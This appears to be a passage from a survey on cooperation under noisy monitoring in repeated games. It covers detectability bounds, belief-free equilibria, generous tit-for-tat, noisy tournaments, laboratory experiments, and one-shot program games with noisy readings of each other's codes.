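Any difference between p and q, however small, satisfies the rank conditions. If defection raises the chance of a bad signal only from 0.50 to 0.51, the theorem still applies, but the players must shift 45 times as much after a bad signal as in the example above, which requires a δ much closer to 1. The theorem holds the signals fixed and lets δ approach 1, so it doesn't cover cases in which signals become less informative as players become more patient.

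This happens when players move very often. Each round then matters less relative to the future, but it also produces less information. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's duopoly, the two firms adjust their output at intervals of length Δ and see an average price with normally distributed noise. A firm's gain from overproducing for one interval is proportional to Δ, so the added risk of a price war needed to deter it is also proportional to Δ. But the effect of overproduction on the price, relative to the noise, shrinks only with the square root of Δ. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that the chance of a false alarm, in a test strong enough to deter overproduction, also falls only at roughly that rate. If the firms move 100 times as often, the benefit of colluding for one interval falls to a hundredth, while the chance that the interval triggers a mistaken price war falls only to about a tenth. For short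 enough intervals, price wars eliminate the whole gain from collusion.

Transfers can't restore full cooperation between these firms because the price depends only on their total output, so pairwise full rank fails. Adding the two firms' incentive constraints together cancels any payment between them and leaves the constraint for joint punishment.

If the interval is fixed, however, patience restores full collusion in this model, even though the firms' deviations look alike. Very patient firms can start price wars only when the price is so low that it is overwhelming evidence of cheating. An independent survey at regular intervals would also help the firms, which could then ignore the price between surveys. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect that separate signals about the two firms would help too, but not much if the signals are nearly the same, because continuation values would then have to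 vary widely.

Sudden events are easier to use than continuous noise. Wolitzky considers a "bad" event that arrives at random, at rate β while both players cooperate and at a higher rate μ if one defects. As the intervals shrink, the best payoff from joint punishment in the base game approaches 5 − β/(μ − β), so the players can sustain some cooperation. If the events are instead good news, which cooperation makes more frequent, joint punishment supports no cooperation when the intervals are short, because the players would have to punish the absence of news, which is almost certain over a short interval whatever they do.

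Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a general limit on what any combination of patience and precision can achieve. For any Nash equilibrium and any deviation by any player,

gain from deviating ≤ √{ [δ/(1 − δ)] × detectability × payoff variance }.

The gain, the detectability and the variance are averages over the game, with earlier rounds weighted more. Detectability is the χ²-divergence, a standard measure of how much the deviation changes the distribution of signals. For a separate good-or-bad signal about a player who is supposed to cooperate, detectability is (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. It is about 4.3 when p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, but only 0.0004 when p = 0.50 and q = 0.51.

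The payoff variance appears because only future payoffs that depend on the signals can deter players from defecting. Players who can't pay each other therefore can't always cooperate when signals are noisy. If they did, their payoffs would never vary, so the right-hand side would be zero, while the gain from defecting is 1. Patient players can approach an average payoff of 5 but never reach it.

The bound also shows how little the weaker signal can do. Suppose a player cooperates in a share c of rounds, and compare this with defecting always. The gain is c and the detectability is 0.0004c. Payoffs lie between 0 and 6, so their variance is at most 9. Putting these into the inequality and squaring both sides gives

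c ≤ 0.0036 × δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, no player cooperates in more than about 3 percent of rounds in any equilibrium. The bound permits full cooperation only when δ is above 0.996.

This bound is much tighter than earlier ones, which allowed incentives to grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) rather than its square root. Wolitzky (2024) gives an intuition in *Topics in Repeated Games*. Suppose the players collect signals over a long review and then decide whether to punish. Discounting limits the review to roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds, after which punishment would come too late to matter. Over that many rounds, random variation in the number of bad signals is of order √[1/(1 − δ)], so the chance that one more bad signal tips the decision is of order √(1 − δ).

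Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse for public signals. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and the signals about different players are independent, a folk theorem holds even when detectability and 1 − δ shrink together. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) extends the analysis to large groups in which each player's actions are subject to independent noise. The relevant measure there is channel capacity, the most information the signals can carry about the players' actions. If the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible.

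### Why players with private signals may never punish

The 2023 bound holds for both public and private signals, but the folk theorem behind it holds only for public ones. When each player sees only his own signal, the first difficulty is getting anyone to punish.

Suppose Row and Column both intend to play grim trigger, and each gets a private signal about the other with independent errors. After the first round, Row's signal is bad. Row knows that Column's strategy was to cooperate in that round, so he attributes the signal to noise, no matter how rare false alarms are. Column's next move depends on Column's own signal, and Row's signal contains no information about that. Row assigns probability 0.95 to Column having seen a good signal, the same probability he would assign if his own signal had been good.

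Row's best reply is therefore the same after either signal. If he strictly prefers to keep cooperating, he does so whatever he sees. Column anticipates this and defects, since Row will not punish the defection.

Wolitzky proves the point in a two-round model. The players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in the first round and, in the second, a game in which they can coordinate on a good or a bad outcome. If signals are independent and each player strictly prefers what his strategy prescribes, both defect in the first round at *any* positive error rate, though they can cooperate when signals are perfect. Hitoshi Matsushima extended the result to infinitely repeated games in 1991. He found that if players use strategies that don't randomise and that ignore information with no bearing on what the other player has seen, they just repeat the one-round equilibrium.

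Private signals cause less trouble when they nearly always agree. After a bad signal, Row still believes that Column is innocent, but he expects that Column saw a bad signal too and will start punishing, so he does better by punishing too. Mailath and Morris showed that equilibria for public signals remain equilibria when players' signals differ slightly, provided players strictly prefer their prescribed actions and look back only a limited number of rounds. Players can also make private signals public by announcing them, an approach developed by Compte and, separately, by Kandori and Matsushima.

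With independent signals and no announcements, one solution is to have the players start with some real doubt about each other. Sekiguchi in 1997 and Bhaskar and Obara in 2002 built equilibria in which players randomise at the start. Suppose Column defects in the first round with probability 0.1 and tends to continue as he began. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, a bad signal raises Row's estimate that Column defected from 10 percent to about 53 percent, and a good signal lowers it to about 6 percent. Row now has a reason to respond to his signals. But Column randomises only if he is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and usually each player must randomise to make the other willing to do so. Each must also track what the other is likely to believe. Wolitzky calls the constructions delicate and hard to generalise.

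### Equilibria in which beliefs don't matter

In 2002, Ely and Välimäki, and separately Piccione, found a way to avoid tracking beliefs. In a "belief-free" equilibrium, each player's strategy keeps the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history, so neither needs to guess what the other has seen.

In the base game, one simple rule is enough. Each player cooperates in the first round and after every good signal. After a bad signal he cooperates with probability g, his generosity, and otherwise defects. Consider what Row gains by cooperating in some round. It costs him 1 now. It also lowers the chance that Column sees a bad signal by q − p, and a bad signal would make Column 1 − g less likely to cooperate in the next round. Column's cooperation is worth 5 to Row, whatever Row himself does. So Row is indifferent when

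5δ(1 − g)(q − p) = 1.

At δ = 0.9, p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, this gives g of about 0.51. If both players use the rule, neither can gain by deviating, so it is an equilibrium whether or not their signals are correlated.

The payoff is easy to calculate, because a player who is always indifferent gets the same as if he cooperated in every round. False alarms then cost him 5δp(1 − g) on average. Substituting the condition for indifference turns this into p/(q − p), so each player averages

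5 − p/(q − p),

or 4.89. This is exactly the best payoff from joint punishment with a public signal. The players lose nothing further from being unable to coordinate their punishments, but patience doesn't reduce the loss either.

The loss is small when signals are nearly perfect. Wolitzky shows how, in that case, a related rule that gives each player a cooperative and an uncooperative state can support any pair of payoffs strictly between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski later studied belief-free equilibria in general, and Hörner and Olszewski used related methods to prove a folk theorem for almost perfect private signals.

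Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2011, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2022) removes the requirement that signals be almost perfect. It shows that the folk theorem holds "generically", that is, except in special cases, for any number of players, as long as each has sufficiently many possible signals. The players don't need to talk or share a public coin toss. The minimax in this theorem is the one that the other players can enforce without randomising. The requirement of many signals is substantial, since each player in the base game sees only "good" or "bad".

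More recent work considers particular patterns of private information. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) considers players on a network who see only their neighbours' moves and can send messages only to their neighbours. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any single player is removed. In other networks, news of a defection might have to pass through the player who defected.

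### The complaint about indifference

These results show that cooperation is possible with private signals, but many economists doubt that people would play this way. Block and Levine complain that the equilibria depend on "elaborately calibrated indifference", which makes them hard to play and unlikely to occur in practice. In the base-game rule, Row should defect about half the time after a bad signal and never after a good one. He has no reason of his own to do this, because a bad signal doesn't make him think that Column defected and he gets the same payoff whatever he does. He varies his behaviour only because Column would defect if he didn't.

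Wolitzky supposes that each player's preferences vary slightly from round to round. If cooperating lowers Row's payoff by 1.01 today instead of 1, he is no longer indifferent and defects, whatever signal he saw. If it lowers his payoff by 0.99, he cooperates. His behaviour then depends on these small changes in preference instead of the signal, so Column no longer has a reason to cooperate. Some belief-free equilibria break down under such disturbances, though Wolitzky describes the question as subtle and not fully understood.

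The discount factor causes a similar problem. The value g = 0.51 is right only for players with a δ of 0.9. If Row's δ is 0.91, cooperating loses him 1 now and gains him about 1.01 later, so he cooperates after every signal and never punishes. If it is 0.89, he always defects. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. With public signals, a folk theorem still holds, but under stronger conditions and for a smaller set of payoffs. With private, independent signals, the players in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma defect in every round.

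One response is to look for equilibria in which players strictly prefer to follow their strategies. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) does this for players who can communicate.

Another response is to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy. Fudenberg and Levine used this idea for private signals in 1991. It suits patient players, for whom one round hardly matters. At δ = 0.999, a single defection adds only 0.001 to a player's average payoff, so a player who ignores gains of that size will punish when he is supposed to, even if he believes the other is innocent. Block and Levine find this theory simpler and more appealing than the exact one, but they note that a player may realise he has been lucky and that the other has very favourable signals about him.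 He could then safely defect for a while, and the theory gives no reason why he should pass up the gain. Their remedy is to let players sometimes directly detect an intention to defect, so that even a small chance of discovery outweighs a small gain.

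## How much forgiveness pays: tournaments, evolutionary models and laboratory experiments

A repeated game can have many equilibria, and some may be too delicate for people to play. Researchers have used computer tournaments, simulated evolution and laboratory experiments to find out which strategies do well and which people choose. When moves are noisy, a strategy's success depends largely on how often it cooperates with a player who seems to have defected.

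### How one error spreads between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Row and Column both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated so far. In round 10 Column misreads Row's cooperation as a defection.

| Round | Row | Column | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | cooperates | cooperates | Column misreads Row's move |
| 11 | cooperates | defects | Column retaliates for round 10 |
| 12 | defects | cooperates | Row retaliates for round 11, and Column copies Row's cooperation |
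| 13 | cooperates | defects | Column retaliates for round 12, and Row copies Column's cooperation |

From round 11 on, both players read every move correctly, but they take turns defecting. Each gets 0 and 6 in turn, an average of 3 instead of 5. Only another error can end the alternation, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. If Column misreads Row's defection in round 12, both cooperate in round 13. If Row misreads Column's cooperation instead, both defect.

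The long-run effect is easy to calculate when errors are symmetric, so that each player misreads cooperation and defection with the same probability ε. In the report's notation, p = ε and q = 1 − ε. Let x be the probability that a player cooperates in a given round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the next round if the other cooperated and he read it correctly, or if the other defected and he misread it. The probability in the next round is therefore

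x(1 − ε) + (1 − x)ε.

This equals x only when x = 1/2. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players therefore cooperate half the time and average 3, whether they misread one move in a thousand or one in ten.

The error rate determines only how quickly cooperation between two tit-for-tat players declines. With 1% errors, cooperation takes about 34 rounds to fall to 75%. At δ = 0.9, when a game lasts ten rounds on average, the same pair still cooperates in about 92% of rounds. Tit-for-tat's weakness therefore matters much more in long games than in short ones.

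The figure of one half also depends on the symmetry of the errors. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, as in earlier examples, two tit-for-tat players cooperate about 91% of the time in the long run. They overlook half of all defections, which has the same effect as forgiving them and ends most feuds quickly.

### Generous tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat forgives on purpose. It is the rule from the previous section's belief-free equilibrium, in which a player cooperates with probability g after a bad signal. When both players use it and errors are symmetric, their long-run rate of cooperation is

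x = [g + ε(1 − g)] / [g + 2ε(1 − g)].

With g = 0 this is one half again, but even a little generosity raises it a lot.

| Generosity of both players | Cooperation with 1% errors | Cooperation with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 76.3% |
| 1/3 | 98.1% | 91.7% |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 98.8% |

A player who forgives everything invites exploitation, so there is a limit to how generous he can safely be, which Per Molander worked out in 1985. When players are patient and errors are very rare, the limit follows from two ways of exploiting a generous player. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for being exploited.

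Suppose Row defects once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains T − R in that round. In the next round Column defects with probability 1 − g, which costs Row R − S. The single defection doesn't pay if T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), that is, if

g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The same condition rules out alternating between defection and cooperation.

Now suppose Row defects in every round. Column forgives him with probability g each time, so Row averages gT + (1 − g)P. This is no more than R if

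g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

A safe level of generosity has to deter both kinds of exploitation, so the greatest one is

**g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.**

With the base game's payoffs, both terms are 0.8, because defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does. Most tournaments use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S. The two terms are then 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3, which comes from the term for the occasional defector. Generosity can be much higher in the base game because a defection gains little compared with the payoff lost to a retaliation.

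Errors lower the limit slightly. With 5% errors and g = 0.8, two generous players cooperate about 99% of the time and average 4.95. But a player who always defects against one of them meets cooperation in 81% of rounds and averages 5.05. In the base game the exact limit for patient players is 1 − 1/[5(1 − 2ε)], or about 0.78 at 5% errors, which still gives nearly 99% cooperation. (Programs that meet once face a similar limit on generosity.)

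At this limit, a generous player's partner averages about 4.94 whether he always cooperates, always defects or does anything in between. Generous tit-for-tat is then a "zero-determinant" strategy, a class that Press and Dyson identified in 2012. Such a strategy imposes a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, no matter how the other player plays. Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, looked for every strategy that does this when each player privately misreads some moves and reacts only to the last round. They found only zero-determinant strategies and those that ignore the last round altogether, so one player can still control the other's payoff when there is noise.

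### Generosity in an evolving population

Nowak and Sigmund (1992) simulated a population in which strategies that score well become more common. *Evolution of Communication in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds* describes a run with 121 strategies, each defined by its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and its probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Noise kept these probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the strategy closest to tit-for-tat cooperated with probability 0.99 after the other player cooperated and 0.01 after the other player defected.

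This version of tit-for-tat took over the population early. A strategy that forgave 10% of defections then replaced it, and an even more generous one replaced that. The winner was generous tit-for-tat, which Patrick Grim describes in a later paper on the model as almost always repaying cooperation but sometimes forgiving defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the share of defections it forgives settles near the limit of 1/3.

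Unconditional defectors do well as long as there are overly trusting players to exploit. Tit-for-tat can displace them because they gain little from playing against it. Once defectors are rare, players mostly meet other cooperators, and retaliating after errors loses them more than it protects. More forgiving strategies then score better, unless they forgive so much that defectors could return.

In such a simulation, a strategy competes only with the others included. Nowak and Sigmund's 121 strategies all reacted only to the other player's last move. Generous tit-for-tat's success among them doesn't show that it would withstand a strategy that had a longer memory or also took account of its own last move.

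### Win-stay, lose-shift

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) allowed strategies to react to both players' last moves. Four numbers describe such a "memory-one" strategy, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of a round (Axelrod-Python software manual, *Overview of strategies*). In this larger set, the successful strategy was win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov or perfect tit-for-tat. A player repeats his last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches if it earned one of the two lower ones. This amounts to cooperating if both players made the same move in the last round and defecting otherwise.

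Suppose Row defects by accident while Column cooperates. Row gets 6, so he defects again, while Column gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation after two disturbed rounds. Misreading a move has a similar effect. If Column wrongly thinks that Row defected, Column defects in the next round, both defect in the round after that, and then both cooperate.

The round of mutual defection also deters deliberate cheating. In the base game, a defector gains 1 at once and loses 4 in the next round, so without errors the strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ is at least 1/4. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain and the loss are both 2, so one round of punishment is not quite enough to deter cheating for any δ below 1.

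Win-stay, lose-shift has a further advantage over generous tit-for-tat in an evolving population. If it defects by accident against someone who always cooperates, it earns 6 and meets no retaliation, so it keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread among players who use it. Generous tit-for-tat players cooperate with them, which lets unconditional cooperators spread and eventually gives defectors someone to exploit.

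However, it does badly against unconditional defectors because it switches back to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. In the base game, it averages 0.5 while the defector averages 3.5. It also recovers from errors less smoothly than a generous player does. With 5% errors, two players who use it cooperate about 86% of the time, compared with 99% for generous tit-for-tat with g = 0.8.

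### Contrition and why it needs shared knowledge

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and win-stay, lose-shift with another remedy, contrition. A contrite tit-for-tat player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation and keeps cooperating. Suppose Row defects by accident in round 10 and Column retaliates in round 11. Ordinary tit-for-tat would have Row retaliate in round 12, but a contrite Row cooperates, and the feud ends. He still punishes a defection he didn't provoke, so contrition doesn't make him easier to exploit.

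The contrite rule works only if Row knows that his own move went wrong. Suppose instead that Row cooperated in round 10 but Column misread the move as a defection. Column defects in round 11, believing this is justified. Row believes he has done nothing to provoke it, so he retaliates in round 12. Column also believes he has done nothing wrong and treats the retaliation as a new offence. Both players follow the contrite rule correctly, yet they alternate defections exactly as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

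Contrition requires a player to know when the other has grounds for retaliation. Under public monitoring he knows this, even if the signal is false. Row can see that the public signal about him was bad, expect one round of punishment and accept it. With private signals he can't tell when he should accept punishment. Generosity doesn't depend on this knowledge, because a generous player need not know whether the bad signal was true or who made the mistake.

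Contrition also repairs only a player's own mistakes. If a contrite player's partner uses ordinary tit-for-tat and defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates, the partner copies the retaliation, and the alternation begins. This helps to explain the results of Wu and Axelrod, who combined tournaments, simulated populations and theoretical analysis. They found that generosity worked very well when the other players' strategies were not adapted to noise. When those strategies were adapted to noise, contrition did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift, which had done well in Nowak and Sigmund's populations, was not robust.

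The two results on win-stay, lose-shift are consistent. The strategy does best among players who punish it for cheating and let it recover from errors, but it loses a lot of payoff in a population with many defectors because it offers them cooperation every second round.

### Tournaments with noise

In a tournament, people submit strategies and each one plays every other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two well-known tournaments without noise around 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. Critics soon pointed out that it handles errors poorly. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, therefore held a tournament with noise. Tit-for-tat did rather badly, and the strategies that did well were generally generous, meaning that they cooperated more than their partners did.

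Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original Fortran code of the 63 entries to Axelrod's second tournament and ran them again. Each pair of strategies played five matches, between 63 and 308 moves long, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Without noise, tit-for-tat won 63% of 25,000 repetitions of the tournament. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original tournament, won 31%, so different random numbers could easily have given Axelrod a different winner.

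Knight and colleagues then added a 1% chance that a player would make the opposite of the intended move. The average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, several entries from the middle of the ranking rose to the top, and tit-for-tat fell below tenth place. By the calculation above, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in only about 66% of rounds over a match of average length.

Borufsen's entry, which came tenth, forgives particular incidents but doesn't tolerate a partner who defects regularly. It behaves much like tit-for-tat, with added steps for escaping from alternating retaliation and from mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checks how often the other player has cooperated, and it starts defecting if the other seems to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

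The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated 61% of the time, a little less than average, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time. This seems to conflict with Bendor and colleagues' finding that generosity pays. But Axelrod's entrants had written for a game without noise, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, and many would probably have added some form of error correction had they known about the noise. Forgiveness is worth less when the partner cannot restore cooperation himself, and some partners exploit it.

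The results changed again when Knight and colleagues made the field more varied by adding 209 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library to the 63 original entries. In the tournament without noise, most of the leading strategies had been trained by computer instead of designed by hand, and they exploited weaker opponents. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Some original entries did better with noise, and the highest came fifth with 1% errors and third with 5% errors. Knight and colleagues suggest that these entries were too complicated for the cooperative field of 1980 but had mechanisms that became useful once errors were common.

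Another approach is to judge each defection separately. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, designed a program for the noisy game that tries to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones. It learns the other player's usual behaviour and at first treats a departure from it as an accident. If the new behaviour persists, it infers that the other player has changed strategy. It can therefore be very forgiving towards a reliable partner and much less so towards others.

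A tournament measures how well a strategy does on average against a particular set of opponents. In an equilibrium, each strategy must be a best reply to the others, but a tournament's winner may not be a best reply even to the field it beat. The losing entrants also cannot revise their strategies. Simulated evolution partly makes up for this because the field changes as unsuccessful strategies disappear, but it can select only among the strategies the modeller includes.

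### People forgive the first offence

Laboratory experiments can show whether people adopt forgiving strategies on their own. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and players then changed partners. In the main treatments, the computer changed each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Players saw the resulting moves and learned when the computer had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

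Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8 points, depending on the treatment. (In the base game it costs 1 and gives 5.) When the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and it was also the most common and most profitable strategy. Players in that treatment cooperated 32% of the time. When the benefit was 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, cooperative equilibria existed, and cooperation rose to between 49% and 61%. In these three treatments, players who used cooperative strategies also earned more than those who did not.

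Fudenberg and colleagues call a player *lenient* if he doesn't punish the first defection, and *forgiving* if he tries to return to cooperation after he has started punishing. In the treatments with cooperative equilibria, players cooperated in 63–77% of rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar experiments without noise. After cooperation had broken down, players offered to cooperate again in 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28% without noise. The difference in leniency is much clearer than the difference in forgiveness. The comparison is somewhat rough, since most of the noiseless data come from experiments with other payoffs and shorter games.

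Leniency makes sense when errors are this common. A partner who always means to cooperate will seem to defect in one round out of eight, but in both of two given consecutive rounds only one time in 64. Many players said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after one defection and started to defect only after two or three.

To identify the strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 and estimated what share of the players used each. The most common cooperative ones punished only after two or three consecutive defections. Some, such as tit-for-two-tats, punished briefly, and others defected for ever. Relatively few players used ordinary tit-for-tat. About 65% used strategies that looked back more than one round, compared with 28% in the games without noise. The method can't detect a strategy that isn't on the list, and it assumes that each player used one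 strategy, apart from random mistakes, in all the games analysed.

Win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium when the benefit was four times the cost, but few players used it. When the benefit was 2 or 2.5 times the cost, no memory-one strategy (one that depends only on the last round) could support a cooperative equilibrium, but the players cooperated anyway. The simulations that restrict players to memory-one strategies therefore predict poorly how people behave in this game.

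These results are evidence that people respond to the incentives the theory identifies, but not that the players had reached an equilibrium. No strategy had a share of more than 30% in any treatment. A substantial number of players always defected even when this earned them little, and a substantial number cooperated when defection would have earned them more. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the players had not fully learned how others were playing. Tit-for-two-tats can also be exploited. Without errors, a player who defects every second round never triggers its punishment and averages 5.5 against it in the base game. Tit-for-two-tats therefore does well only as long as few players are looking for lenient partners to exploit.

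More noise didn't always mean less cooperation. When the benefit was four times the cost, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. Greater leniency seems to have made up for the lower error rate but not the higher one. FORRT's replication atlas lists one replication attempt, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

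### Public and private signals in the laboratory

In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, both players saw the same moves. In theory, cooperation should be much harder with private signals. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this by changing only what the players could see. In one group, players saw each other's moves perfectly. In another, both players saw a signal about each move that was wrong with probability 0.1. In the last group, each player saw only the signal about his partner's move. The expected payoffs were the same in all three groups, and each game continued with probability 0.9.

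Players sustained cooperation in all three groups, and according to the 2015 working paper they cooperated about as often with private signals as with public signals or no noise. Partners made the same move slightly less often when signals were private. Strategies differed more between the groups than cooperation rates did. The most common cooperative strategies were all lenient when signals were noisy, but none was lenient when players saw moves perfectly. Players were also less willing to return to cooperation after a punishment when signals were private than when they were public.

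Aoyagi and colleagues explain why leniency, meaning overlooking a single bad signal, is especially useful when signals are private. If Row defects after a bad signal, Column will probably get a bad signal about Row and start to punish, but if Row cooperates anyway, Column will probably never know that Row got a bad signal.

An experiment by Matsushima and Toyama (2013), which the working paper discusses, is a sharper test of whether people play the belief-free equilibria from the previous section. The condition for indifference in the base game was 5δ(1 − g)(q − p) = 1. When signals become more accurate, q − p rises, so 1 − g must fall, which means players should react less to a bad signal. At δ = 0.9, they should defect after 49% of bad signals when p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, but after only 25% when p = 0.05 and q = 0.95. Matsushima and Toyama's players instead reacted more strongly when signals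 were more accurate, as one would expect if they treated a signal as evidence of what their partner did. In a belief-free equilibrium, that evidence doesn't affect a player's best choice.

Private information can still destroy cooperation in other settings. In an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009), players in groups of 6 or 14 met a different partner each round and didn't see what happened in other pairs. Cooperation was possible in theory, because players could respond to any defection by defecting on everyone and so spread the punishment through the group, but it broke down. Leniency depends on being able to learn from a series of signals, which a fixed partner makes possible.

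### When a bad signal becomes proof

If people are lenient because they can't be sure that their partner defected, better evidence could make them less lenient. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) studied this with 136 students in Konstanz. Both players saw a public signal of each move, which was wrong with probability 0.2. In one group, the two signals were independent. In the other, they always matched if both players had made the same move and were independent otherwise, so a mismatch proved that exactly one player had defected.

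Correlated signals make a simple strategy possible. Both players cooperate as long as their signals match, even if both are bad, and defect forever after a mismatch. The signals never differ when both players cooperate, so there are no false alarms. This strategy is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54, whereas the ordinary grim trigger strategy with independent signals requires a δ of at least 0.81. Bao and colleagues set the probability of continuing at 0.8, between these two thresholds, and predicted more cooperation with correlated signals.

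Players cooperated about equally often with correlated signals (78% of the time) and independent ones (79%). Many had understood the correlation. An estimated 40% used the trigger strategy based on mismatches, and another 16% used a version of tit-for-tat based on them. But some partners did defect, which often made the signals differ, and the players who relied on mismatches then punished immediately and, in most cases, permanently. With independent signals, an estimated 76% of players cooperated unconditionally. After cooperating and receiving a good signal about their own move and a bad one about their partner's, players cooperated again 79% of the time with independent signals but only 33% with correlated ones.

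Bao and colleagues take the threshold of 0.81 to mean that cooperation can't be an equilibrium with independent signals, but this holds only for grim trigger. In their game, cooperating costs a player 8 units and is worth 18 to the partner. Generous tit-for-tat keeps the partner indifferent if

18 × 0.8 × (1 − g) × 0.6 = 8,

where 0.6 is the difference between q and p. This gives a g of about 0.07, so a slightly generous tit-for-tat is an equilibrium at δ = 0.8. It would produce cooperation in about 76% of the first five rounds, close to the 79% that Bao and colleagues observed.

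However, the players were not following this equilibrium, which would have them forgive 7% of bad signals; they forgave about 80%. A cooperation rate that matches a prediction can therefore come from quite different behaviour, and such lenient players would have been easy to exploit. Bao and colleagues suggest that the players may have cared more about one another because they had chatted with their partner for two minutes before each game. In the groups with correlated signals, the same friendly conversations didn't prevent harsh punishment, because players could not give each other the benefit of the doubt after a mismatch.

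## Theorems on program games: when a noisy reading can sustain cooperation

The players in these experiments had several rounds to find out whether to trust a partner, but a program that plays once must act on a single reading. Even an unreliable reading can sustain cooperation, and the accuracy it needs is easy to calculate in the base game.

### Codes of conduct

The model comes from *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999; journal version 2007), which deals with symmetric two-player games. Block and Levine extend it to more players and to games in which the players have different roles.

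In the extended model, all players first choose a code of conduct at the same time. A code specifies an action for every player after every signal that player might receive. The player who chooses it is committed to his own part, and the rest sets out what he thinks the others should do. Each player i then privately receives a signal yᵢ. The probability π(y | r) of a set of signals y depends on r, the list of all the codes that the players have chosen. Finally, each player takes the action that his own code prescribes for his signal. Player i's expected payoff is

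Uᵢ(r) = Σ uᵢ(the actions the codes prescribe after y) × π(y | r),

where the sum runs over all possible sets of signals.

Block and Levine call such games "self-referential", because each code both responds to signals and influences the signals that other players receive.

A code also covers what the other players should do, which lets players with different roles follow the same code. In a symmetric game, two players can check whether they have the same strategy. A citizen and a politician can't, because they have different actions to choose from, but they can check whether they agree on how citizens and politicians should behave. Block and Levine define following the same code as having this agreement.

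For programs, they take "the same" to mean written in exactly the same way, so the model inherits the fragility of Howard's exact-copy program.

### How accurate a single reading must be

In Block and Levine's one-shot example, each player gets a good or a bad reading. Each reading is bad with probability p if the two codes are the same and with probability q if they differ, and the readings are independent. The payoffs are those of the base game.

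Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a code can ignore the reading and always defect. A code that always cooperates is not part of any equilibrium, because the other player would defect against it and get 6. The code that can support cooperation is the one that cooperates after a good reading and defects after a bad one.

If both players use this code, each program cooperates with probability 1 − p. A player gains 5 when the other program cooperates and loses 1 when his own does, compared with mutual defection. Each therefore averages

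1 + 5(1 − p) − (1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

Suppose one player submits a program that always defects. The other program now gets a bad reading with probability q, so it cooperates with probability 1 − q, and the defector averages

1 + 5(1 − q) = 6 − 5q.

No other deviation does better. Any different code gets a bad reading with the same probability q, and a player who has to accept that probability might as well defect. The cooperative code is therefore an equilibrium when 5 − 4p ≥ 6 − 5q, that is, when

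**q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.**

When q is above this threshold, a player who deviates does strictly worse, so the equilibrium doesn't depend on indifference.

If there are no false alarms, detecting one deviator in five is enough. With a false-alarm rate of p = 0.05, the detection rate q must be at least 0.24. At that p and q = 0.5, players who follow the code average 4.80 and a defector averages 3.50. False alarms make following the code less worthwhile, so each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by 0.8 percentage points.

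The reasoning that stopped players from punishing in the repeated game with private signals has no effect here, because the players fixed their programs' responses before any readings arrived.

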